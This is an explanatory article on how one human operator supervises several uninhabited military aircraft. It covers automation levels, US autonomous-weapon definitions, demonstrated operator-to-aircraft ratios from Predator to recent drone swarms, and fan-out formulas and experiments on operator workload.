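# Human-on-the-loop control of multiple uninhabited aircraft

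## What does it mean to supervise several aircraft from on the loop?

Armed forces use uninhabited aircraft, which fly with no crew aboard, to watch, search and strike, and people on the ground have always had to direct them. When *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the field, the American Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two. Military planners wanted one operator to direct several aircraft instead. Human-on-the-loop control is one way to do this. The aircraft do most of the work by themselves, while the operator sets goals, watches and can step in.

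In a hypothetical mission, one operator at a control station supervises four aircraft in flight, A, B, C and D, each carrying a camera and a guided weapon. Their task is to search open country for a mobile rocket launcher. Forty minutes into the search, the recognition software on C marks a vehicle at the edge of a wood as a possible launcher. At the same moment, B is running low on fuel, and A and D are still searching.

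### Flying, navigating and managing the mission

Each of these aircraft needs three kinds of control, one nested inside another. The innermost is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable from second to second. The next is navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones and defended areas. The outermost is managing the mission and the payload (the cameras, other sensors or weapons on board), which includes deciding where to look, what an image shows and what to do about it. Cummings and colleagues add a task that cuts across all three: checking intermittently that the engine, fuel and communications are within normal limits.

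The nesting matters because when an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. For example, an aircraft that has stalled can't carry out a search. An operator who flies by hand must therefore attend to flying first, and can give navigation and the mission only the attention that is left. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who had too much to attend to or attended to the tasks in the wrong order.

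An operator supervising four aircraft cannot fly them by hand, since steering one would leave three unattended, so flying is the first task to automate. Cummings and colleagues compared nine experimental set-ups in which one person handled aircraft, missiles or air traffic, and the researchers had automated the flying in all nine without discussing the choice. Navigation is the next task to automate. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, operators who navigated and ran the sensors by hand could manage one aircraft, and an autopilot that took over the routes raised the number to two. Set-ups with four or five aircraft all included some automated help with navigation. In the air traffic study, one controller handled eleven aircraft with software whose navigation decisions took effect unless the controller vetoed them in time. Software did all the navigation in two set-ups, with eight and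 twelve vehicles, but those vehicles were one-way munitions, which allow little time for human involvement. All these figures come from simulators, and Cummings and colleagues rated the automation afterwards, using studies that were not designed for the comparison. The figures are therefore better evidence for the order in which tasks must be automated than for any particular limit on the number of aircraft.

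Health checks alone can fill an operator's working day. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military operators to watch five simulated aircraft each, comparing 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes on average, and the operators could not imagine coping with a sixth. When the software flagged abnormal values and showed all five aircraft on one screen, the time fell to two minutes. Porat and colleagues use "supervising" only for this health monitoring and "controlling" for managing the mission and payload. They put the limit for an experienced operator at 15 aircraft for supervising and three for controlling. A claim that one person supervises 15 aircraft may therefore refer only to monitoring systems such as engines and fuel, not to dealing with targets.

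In the example, the operator mostly keeps the outermost task. In 2007, Cummings and colleagues thought that automation could not, in general, do the judging and abstract reasoning this task requires. Software now does some of that work, as the marked vehicle by the wood shows, so the question of who decides what now applies to this task.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The "loop" in these phrases is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that leads to a given action, such as a change of route or the release of a weapon. A human is in the loop if the system cannot perform the action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. If the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene, the human is out of the loop. (The "out-of-the-loop problem" of the human-factors literature is something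 else: the difficulty that a person who has only been monitoring has in noticing a failure and taking over.)

Supervisory control is a broader term than on-the-loop control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan used it for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, receives feedback and intervenes occasionally, instead of steering by hand. Such a supervisor may be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others.

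Two arrangements are common in such systems, and they handle the fuel problem on aircraft B differently. B must go home, and the other three aircraft must divide its part of the search area between them. Under management by consent, the software displays a new plan, and nothing changes until the operator accepts it. Under management by exception, the software displays the same plan, and the aircraft follow it unless the operator stops them within a time limit. That limit was about 15 seconds in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system during the Iraq war, according to Cummings and colleagues.

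The two arrangements differ most when the operator does not answer. Suppose the operator is studying the vehicle by the wood and misses the message. Under management by consent, B's sector goes unsearched, and B may stay out too long. The new plan takes effect under management by exception, but no person has checked it. Experiments have given mixed results on which arrangement serves the operator better.

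Management by exception is only one form of on-the-loop control. An autopilot, for example, corrects for a gust of wind without notifying the operator or allowing a veto, so the operator can only see the result and take over.

### Levels of automation

Many arrangements lie between full manual control and full automation. Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten of them in 1978, in a scale that researchers still cite. Cummings and colleagues merged some of the steps, leaving six, which the table applies to aircraft B's fuel problem.

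| Level on the 1978 scale | Who does what | Aircraft B runs low on fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The operator notices the fuel reading and works out a new search plan |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options | The software lists every workable way to divide B's sector |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options down | The software lists a few good ones |
| 4–5 | The computer offers one option and carries it out on approval (management by consent) | The software shows one new plan and waits |
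| 6 | The computer offers one option and carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time (management by exception) | The software shows one new plan and a countdown |
| 7–10 | The computer decides and acts | B turns for home, and A, C and D take over its sector |

The top four levels of the original scale differ in how much the person learns about the action, from a report every time to a report only if the computer's own rules call for one. Cummings and colleagues merged them because the person has no part in the decision. The difference still matters for oversight, because an operator is on the loop only if they learn that B has turned for home in time to call it back.

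A scale of this kind assigns one number to a decision, but a decision has several parts. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers assign a level separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Aircraft C's information gathering is highly automated, since its camera scans the ground without anyone pointing it. Its analysis is too, because software picks the vehicle out of the picture. The decision to fly closer might be at level 5, where the software proposes a route and waits for approval. Once the operator approves, the aircraft flies the route unaided, so acting is also highly automated. Level 5 would therefore describe only one of C's four functions. Cummings and colleagues rated only the deciding, so two set-ups with the same rating may have differed a good deal in how much the software filtered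 the information before the operator saw it.

The four functions apply to each of the three nested tasks, so a single label for the whole system is even less informative. In the example, the operator is on the loop for navigation, because the aircraft choose their own routes and the operator can overrule them. The operator is in the loop for weapons, because no aircraft can release one without approval, so calling the whole system "human-on-the-loop" would be inaccurate. Such mixed arrangements are common in the research. In a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles that Cummings and colleagues rated, software handled all the flying and navigation, but mission decisions needed the operator's consent.

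However, mixing levels of automation can make operators perform worse. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues in which operators both assigned sensor tasks to aircraft and settled the flight plans. The operators performed better when the two tasks had the same level of automation, because they had less trouble keeping track of what the system was doing by itself. Some designs also let the level change during the mission, so a description of each function may be accurate for only part of a flight.

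### The American weapon categories

Governments classify armed systems by a narrower test. The most often cited definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the American military develops and uses such weapons. It classifies them by who selects the target, regardless of how the aircraft fly, navigate or divide up the search. "Selection" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

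A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once active, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The four aircraft fit this definition if the operator looks at the images from C, decides that the vehicle is a launcher and selects it. The software may still find and track the vehicle, rank it against others, choose the moment to fire and guide the weapon to it. The operator could also select a particular column of vehicles. But the system would not be semi-autonomous if the operator told it to engage any launcher of a certain model in the search area, because the Department of Defense expressly excludes general classes of target from its definition of a specific target group.

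That instruction makes the same four aircraft an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If the aircraft are also designed to let the operator end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, they form an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Such systems are a subset of autonomous weapon systems, so a weapon with a working stop control is still autonomous. The directive would not apply if the aircraft carried only cameras.

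Many writers match semi-autonomous weapons with in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with on the loop, and autonomous weapons with out of the loop. The match is rough because a semi-autonomous weapon may time the shot, so a person can be in the loop for choosing the target but only on the loop, or not even that, for the moment of firing. The loop terms do not appear in the department's directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, noted their absence before the 2023 revision, and the revised text also omits them. Officials still use them. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz, who had been the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, had already written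 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that there is no requirement for a human in the loop.

The wording of the definitions has changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the 2012 and 2023 versions and found that the department had dropped "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. A larger revision may follow. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the head of the department, 90 days to issue an update. That period ended in early September, and it is unconfirmed whether an update has appeared. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

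### The operator's decisions, in order

Over the whole mission, the operator of the four aircraft has six kinds of decision to make.

1. Assigning the task. The operator marks the search area, the no-go zones and the time allowed, and states what the aircraft are to look for. The software divides the area among them.
2. Changing the plan. Fuel runs low, the weather closes in or a new order arrives, and the operator accepts, alters or rejects a new division of the work.
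3. Identifying an object. The operator judges whether the vehicle by the wood really is a launcher, and may send a second aircraft for a view from another side before deciding.
4. Approving an engagement. A correct identification does not settle this. The launcher may be standing next to a farmhouse, or the operator may lack the authority to strike it.
5. Aborting. People may walk into view after the approval, or the operator may notice a mistake. The decision is of use only while the link works and the aircraft or weapon can still respond.
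6. Judging the result. The operator establishes what the weapon hit and with what effect, and whether the search should go on.

With one aircraft, the operator makes these decisions more or less in sequence, but with four the decisions overlap. The operator may have to identify C's vehicle while B's new plan still needs a response.

The weapon category determines which of the six decisions a person still makes for each target. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator identifies and selects the target, even if the software picks the moment to fire. In an operator-supervised autonomous system, the software can identify and select targets, so the operator has to make most judgements about them when assigning the task, before anyone has seen a particular vehicle. Between activation and impact, the only remaining check is the operator's ability to abort. An autonomous system without supervision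 removes that check too.

All six decisions depend on situation awareness. In 1995 the psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. This operator might see that B is low on fuel, understand that B is the only aircraft with a view of the far side of the wood, and expect to lose that view within minutes.

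## Where does one operator already direct several military aircraft?

The mission with aircraft A, B, C and D is hypothetical, but the US Air Force flew four Predators under one pilot as early as 2005. Most demonstrations since then have involved three aircraft or fewer. Manufacturers and state media have reported figures as high as 96, but without independent confirmation.

### Four Predators under one pilot

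Under what the Air Force called multi-aircraft control, one pilot took charge of up to four Predators, propeller-driven aircraft that can each stay in the air for more than 24 hours and carry two Hellfire missiles. A Predator usually had a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, who pointed the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator handled much of their communication with the intelligence agencies. Under multi-aircraft control, each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, and the pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three circled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* described the first tests, which began with two aircraft and went on to four.

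Dumboski (2006) reported for the Air Force, in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, that the system became operational in March 2006 and that a crew flew the first sortie with it in support of the war in Iraq. By July, the pilots, training on real missions, had worked up to controlling three aircraft at once, and the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Dumboski mentions no strike by a pilot controlling several aircraft.

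Pilots and control stations were both scarce. A squadron officer told Dumboski that stations were limited and that the system allowed more sorties per pilot and per station. The shortage then grew worse. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, reports that round-the-clock patrols by Predators and the larger Reapers increased by 660 per cent between 2004 and 2009. Each patrol needed several pilots working in shifts.

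In the Air Force briefing *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, Mathewson (2009) calculated that 50 continuous patrols needed 570 pilots under the existing system but would need only 250 with multi-aircraft control, or 150 if software also ran half of the patrols. The briefing advertised one pilot for up to four aircraft, but the figure of 250 assumed only two patrols per control station, plus one aircraft in transit. The remaining capacity was a reserve for busy periods.

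These figures also count only pilots. In the crew structure that McGrogan and Schneider describe, every aircraft keeps its sensor operator and intelligence coordinator, so four aircraft need nine people at a time instead of twelve. The software could keep an aircraft circling, but people still did the surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Donald Hoffman, an Air Force general, said sensor operators could handle simple tasks such as monitoring a site without a pilot, and a pilot would take over if the mission called for a strike.

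The arrangement did not become the norm. By 2011 McGrogan and Schneider were treating multi-aircraft control as a proposal that still lacked a formal operations concept. The official reason for the retreat is unconfirmed, but their analysis suggests that pilot workload is a likely one. They built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks that scored workload from moment to moment. With help from serving pilots, they set 60 as the score above which performance may suffer if the load lasts. During quiet surveillance with one or two aircraft, the score stayed below 25 for 91 per cent of the time and never reached 60. With four aircraft under the same quiet conditions, it was above 60 for 21 per cent of the time. Once the model included fast-changing events, scores regularly passed 100 because tasks overlapped and the pilot had to keep communicating.

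McGrogan and Schneider also estimated how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need if workload set no limit. The saving was 45 per cent with two aircraft per pilot, 60 per cent with three and 67 per cent with four. Two aircraft per pilot therefore gave about two-thirds of the saving available with four, without the overload. These results come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than flight records would be, but they suggest that the case for four aircraft per pilot is poor.

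Emergencies reduce the saving further. One prototype control station had a second pilot's seat so an on-call pilot could take over one or more Predators when a situation became demanding. Shift changes were another obstacle. Machuca (2012), in *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, notes that with a single aircraft, briefing the next crew could take up to 10 per cent of a pilot's mission time. A pilot taking over three or four aircraft has to understand each one's situation before taking control.

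The Air Force's special operations command tried again in December 2023, this time with the MQ-9 Reaper. One pilot and one sensor operator flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* confirms that a single crew controlled all three through one interface. The crew was smaller than in 2006, with two people handling both the flying and the cameras of three aircraft, but the flying was simple. Ordinary control stations handled takeoff and landing, and in between the crew moved the aircraft's orbits and made a climb and a descent. The trial did not include a strike or an emergency, the conditions that caused trouble in the Predator model.

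Dumboski's 2006 report shows that there was an earlier attempt to operate multiple remote aircraft from a single point of control, although an official photo caption by Walter (2023) calls this flight the first.

### CODE and cooperation between aircraft

Multi-aircraft control let one pilot control more aircraft but did little to help the aircraft work together. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on that problem in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) from the mid-2010s until 2019. CODE aimed to let one mission commander set objectives for a group of aircraft, which would then share what they saw and divide the work among themselves.

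DARPA reports that in tests in Arizona in 2018, up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones worked under a human commander. The software planned routes, searched for targets and assigned aircraft to them, including when jamming interfered with communications and satellite navigation. The tests are good evidence that software can coordinate six aircraft in flight, but the strikes were simulated, so nobody had to decide whether to release a live weapon. The simulated aircraft tested the planning software, but they could stall, ice up or lose an engine only if the simulation included those events.

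### A fighter pilot as the operator

In a demonstration in October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, directed one YFQ-44A, an uninhabited jet built by Anduril. The YFQ-44A is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's name for uninhabited jets intended to accompany crewed fighters. The pilot sent broad tactical instructions, and the jet's onboard software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov, citing an announcement by the Department of the Air Force.

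The announcement gives too little information to judge how the work was divided between the human and the software. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software. Instructions to patrol an area and to turn north could both count as "high-level", but the first leaves far more for the software to decide. There was only one aircraft to supervise, so the flight did not test the supervision of several.

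The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032 and 1,000 in all. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, explained the figure of 1,000 as a planning assumption of two for each of 500 fighters. Two is fewer than the four Predators of 2005, but a Predator pilot sat in a ground station and had no other aircraft to fly. A fighter pilot has to survive in the same airspace as the aircraft under their direction, and would have the least attention to spare when those aircraft are most likely to need it. Whether pilots can manage both jobs was still an open question when the Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026, four months before the F-22 flight.

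### Small strike drones

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* in The Straits Times. Armies that lose thousands of drones would like one person to operate several instead.

In January 2026, the US Department of War released a video of a test at an American range. One soldier supervised three small strike drones that attacked separate targets with live warheads, the Polish technology site Chip.pl reported. Each drone ran a copy of Nemyx, a program by the American company Auterion, and the copies exchanged messages to assign targets and set the order of attack. The operator selects a target, and the software controls the rest of the attack. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that if one drone is lost, another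 takes over its target.

If the soldier selected every target, the drones fit the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, even if the soldier did not know which drone would hit which target. The department's release supports the basic facts of the test. The account of how Nemyx divides the targets among the drones comes mainly from Auterion, and a video of successful hits doesn't show how often the system fails.

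Chip.pl describes the test as probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. Ukraine may have done this earlier. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, in combat, with one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attacked automatically. It is unclear whether the bombers needed further approval before they attacked. Swarmer also says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

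Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more of the attack to the operator. The drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. The flight there needs little of the operator's attention, and several armed drones are already overhead when a target appears. One operator could then deal with targets one at a time, which is easier than handling them all at once. A Pasika user in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard told *The Economist* that the system had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, some of which may have been too fast to stop with individual drones. He gave no figures, and neither he nor the company says how many drones one operator controls.

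In March 2026, some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the radio networks through which drones share data are hard to enlarge. That same month, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. Swarming software may have been used, but the number of drones does not show how many people were controlling them. Auterion expected Nemyx to debut in Ukraine within months of the American test, but its use in combat there is unconfirmed.

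### China's Atlas

In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed Atlas, a system in which one command vehicle can supposedly manage up to 96 drones. That is the highest ratio anyone has advertised for a military system of this kind. Each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, so 96 drones fill two launchers. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that CCTV compared the operator to a person flying 100 kites on one string.

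The demonstration was much smaller than the claim. It involved three similar-looking targets, one of them a command vehicle, which Atlas reportedly identified on its own and hit with drones. If so, the software made the identification that the soldier made in the American test, and Atlas would probably count as an autonomous weapon system under the American definitions. But the footage could equally show a rehearsed sequence with a target chosen in advance. SlashGear notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state, and that nobody has independently verified it.

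### American plans for one operator and a mixed fleet

All these systems put one kind of aircraft, or a small matched set, under one person. The Pentagon now wants software that works with any vehicle. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in opening a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* (Jamison, 2026) describes software that would turn a commander's intentions, given by voice, text or touch, into coordinated action by many vehicles.

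The operator would state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities, and the software would assign tasks to the vehicles. In the rocket launcher example, the operator might say "keep the wood under watch until dark and stay away from the village", and never learn that the software had sent B, the aircraft with the least fuel. The Defense Innovation Unit wants operators to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. Evaluators test the entries live, in rounds of increasing difficulty, and consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can connect different kinds of vehicle. ExecutiveGov reported that in November 2026 the department planned to publish the results only after the competition, so no ratio of vehicles to operators has been demonstrated yet.

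Demand for such projects is strong. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command for uninhabited systems, and a November Pentagon memo aims for it to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation from Congress. Neither the plan nor its deadlines are evidence of how many aircraft one person can handle.

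### Demonstrated and advertised ratios

The table gives the number of aircraft per operator, or per pilot where sensor operators shared the work.

| System | Demonstrated | Advertised or planned | Weapons | Who vouches for the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, 2005–06 | 4 in tests, 3 in training on real missions | 4 | Could carry missiles; no strike reported | US Air Force |
| CODE, 2018 | 6 real, with 24 simulated | A group under one commander | Simulated | DARPA |
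| MQ-9, 2023 | 3, with a crew of two | Mixed formations, no number | No strike | US Air Force |
| YFQ-44A, 2026 | 1 | 2 | Simulated | US Air Force |
| Nemyx, 2026 | 3 | No number | Live | US Department of War; Auterion for the software |
| Swarmer, 2025 | 3 | 25 tested, says the company | Live, in combat | Press report |
| Pasika | No number | No number | Live, in combat | One named user |
| Atlas, 2026 | No reliable number | 96 | Said to have hit targets | Chinese state media only |
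| Orchestrator, 2026 | Results unpublished | Many, of mixed types | Not disclosed | None yet |

The best-supported figure for one operator directing aircraft with live weapons is three. Swarmer claims 25, about eight times its reported combat group, and no verified demonstration supports the claim for Atlas. In DARPA's OFFSET trials, one person directed far more vehicles, but they were small and unarmed. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that develops such software, reports supervised teams of 200 aircraft, all of them simulated. The paper describes its evidence as strongest in two other areas, engineering simulation and the tracking of objects in space.

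The demonstrated ratios overstate how much one person was handling. The Predator pilot could fight with one aircraft because the other three were circling over static targets. The MQ-9 crew controlled three aircraft but faced no emergency, and Swarmer's operator searched with only one scout. The ratios also leave out most of the staff. In 2023 the head of the Air Force's special operations command said that keeping one MQ-9 continuously on patrol took more than 150 people. Halving the number of pilots would barely change that total.

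## How many aircraft can one operator supervise?

None of the demonstrated ratios is a general limit. Researchers have tried to calculate such a limit from how long an aircraft can work without the operator's attention and how long the operator needs to attend to it.

### The basic estimate

Suppose aircraft A can search acceptably for 90 seconds without the operator's attention, and the operator then needs 15 seconds to deal with its request. The 90 seconds are A's neglect time and the 15 seconds are its interaction time. (Both figures are only illustrative.) After helping A, the operator has 90 seconds before A needs help again, which is enough for six other aircraft at 15 seconds each. Counting A, the operator can handle seven. In general:

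fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles that one operator can control at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for estimating it for ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the formula also applies to aircraft, now that they are becoming autonomous enough for one person to supervise several.

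Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If aircraft A only has to stay in the air and on its route, it may need no attention for an hour. If the operator has to look at every object that A's software marks, neglect time ends whenever the software marks one.

The estimate holds only under favourable conditions. The aircraft must be alike and have the same tasks, so that one pair of times fits them all. They must also be independent, so that dealing with one neither helps nor disturbs another. The operator must be able to switch between aircraft immediately, without needing a moment to recall what the next one was doing. Requests must also arrive at even intervals.

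Even then, seven aircraft leave the operator no spare time to catch up after a delay. If one request takes 45 seconds instead of 15, every aircraft after it gets help 30 seconds late. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, five aircraft would keep the operator busy for 71 per cent of the time, so a cautious planner would stop at four or five, even before allowing for any delay.

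### Three kinds of waiting

In practice, two aircraft may need the operator at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. In an earlier report, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had warned that operators who divide their attention badly keep vehicles waiting, and that the vehicles may then miss their times on target. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait time:

- Interaction wait time (WTI) is the time an aircraft waits while the operator works out its problem and sends a solution. When B runs low on fuel, this includes the moments the operator spends recalling where B was going.
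- Queuing wait time (WTQ) builds up when the operator is busy with another aircraft. B waits because the operator is studying C's picture of the vehicle by the wood.
- Wait time from loss of situation awareness (WTSA) builds up when B needs help and the operator has not realised it. This can last from seconds to minutes.

Their revised formula, as printed, is:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. The brackets in IT(WTI) do not mean multiplication. They indicate that interaction time already includes the wait during the interaction. WT is all the other waiting, which Cummings and Mitchell add up as follows:

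WT = Σ WTQᵢ + Σ WTSAⱼ

The first sum runs over the X queues that build up (i = 1 to X), and the second over the Y periods in which the operator has lost track of an aircraft's needs (j = 1 to Y).

With 90 seconds of neglect time, 15 of interaction time and 15 of other waiting, fan-out is 90 / (15 + 15) + 1, or 4. The 15 seconds of waiting reduce fan-out from seven aircraft to four. Cummings and Mitchell include waiting in the denominator because it effectively lengthens the interaction, since the aircraft performs below standard until the operator has finished with it. They describe the result as a more conservative upper limit and do not claim to predict the exact number a person could control.

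### The 2008 predictions

To measure the wait times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft each on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown as pilots, but none had operated uninhabited aircraft in service. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plan when targets or threats changed. Each person completed one session with seven events that required replanning and a busier one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike of several hours into 30 minutes.

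Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. One version showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a graphical timeline. A third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth used management by exception for arming and firing the weapons, and gave the operator 30 seconds to object.

Lost situation awareness caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queues. It accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

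Cummings and Mitchell then put the times from the busier sessions into both formulas. The revised formula gave a limit 36 to 67 per cent lower than the basic one, depending on the version of the software. For example, a basic estimate of nine aircraft would fall to about three to six.

The 36 per cent fall was for management by exception, in which the software carried out the arming and firing. That should have meant few queues and short interactions, but the operator still took time to notice that a new threat lay across a route or that an aircraft would reach its target late. The version with warnings and suggestions had unusually long queues because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule.

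These percentages are good evidence that inattention can matter more than queues, but weak evidence for any particular limit. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. Every participant supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test the predicted limits with larger or smaller numbers. Situation awareness was also measured indirectly. The software logged a loss of awareness when an aircraft had a problem and the operator took no action, so it could have counted someone who was thinking without touching the mouse as inattentive.

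### Experiments that varied the number of vehicles

Three other studies did vary the number of vehicles per person. Cummings and Guerlain used missiles that could change target in flight. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) used simulated robots in a maze. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues at NASA, used simulated aircraft similar to the MQ-9 Reaper in busy civil airspace.

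| Experiment | Task | Participants | Vehicles per person | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Redirect missiles to urgent targets, with side tasks | 42 US Navy personnel | 8, 12 or 16 | Three performance scores and situation awareness | All significantly worse with 16 |
| Robots | Fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes | 12 people, mostly students | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Objects fetched minus robots lost | Best with four to six |
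| NASA | Visit surveillance sites and avoid other traffic | 15 active-duty pilots of uninhabited aircraft (16 in the abstract) | 1, 3 or 5 | Separation from traffic, response times, delays and missions completed | Separation held, but delays grew; pilots named about three as comfortable |

The missile study has the highest limit, and *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* cites it as showing that one person can control up to twelve. The study did not test 13, 14 or 15, so performance broke down somewhere between 12 and 16. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also found that being busy 70 per cent of the time was a valid threshold for predicting the decline. However, the operators in the missile study had only the mission to manage.

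The robots needed more help. A participant gave each robot a destination and sometimes corrected its route. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States. This task stood in for recognising something in a video image. Any robot still in the maze after eight minutes counted as lost.

People with two robots retrieved just under eight objects on average. The average was about three higher with six robots and levelled off there, but people also lost more robots with six than with four. The best team size therefore depends on how much a lost robot matters compared with a retrieved object, as Crandall and Cummings point out in a fuller analysis of the same data, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). An army might accept such losses with cheap strike drones but not with Reapers. A model in *Predicting operator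 capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) accounts for this by relating operator performance to mission costs.

The robot study can also be used to test both formulas, because Crandall and Cummings published the average times. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas to those averages.

| Robots | Interaction time (s) | Neglect time (s) | Wait time (s) | Basic fan-out | Fan-out with waits |
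|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(For two robots, Crandall and Cummings print a basic estimate of 2.45, which does not match their own averages.)

Neither formula reliably gives the observed four to six. The basic estimate nearly doubles as the team grows, even though the robots were the same. People with two robots had time to micromanage them and often stepped in before a robot needed help. People with eight left them alone and sent them deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, so a designer cannot assume that a value measured with two aircraft will hold for eight.

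The formula with wait times gives steadier results, but its estimates of fewer than two robots are far too low, since people did best with four to six. A likely reason is that it treats queuing as lost time. By the averages in the table, an operator with eight robots was busy about 93 per cent of the time, so most of the waiting happened while the operator was helping another robot. The formula penalises this waiting as heavily as waiting caused by inattention, although the operator was doing useful work. Even with four robots, one of the better team sizes, the operator was busy about 84 per cent of the time, well above the 70 per cent threshold. Each robot waited longer than it would have in a smaller team, but the team achieved more overall.

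Crandall and Cummings had more success with a computer simulation that used the whole spread of the measured times and modelled how people chose which robot to help next. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for team sizes close to the measured one and poorer for sizes further away. A trial with roughly the intended number of aircraft is therefore more useful to a planner than an extrapolation from two. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, extended the modelling to predict how changes to the team and the design affect performance.

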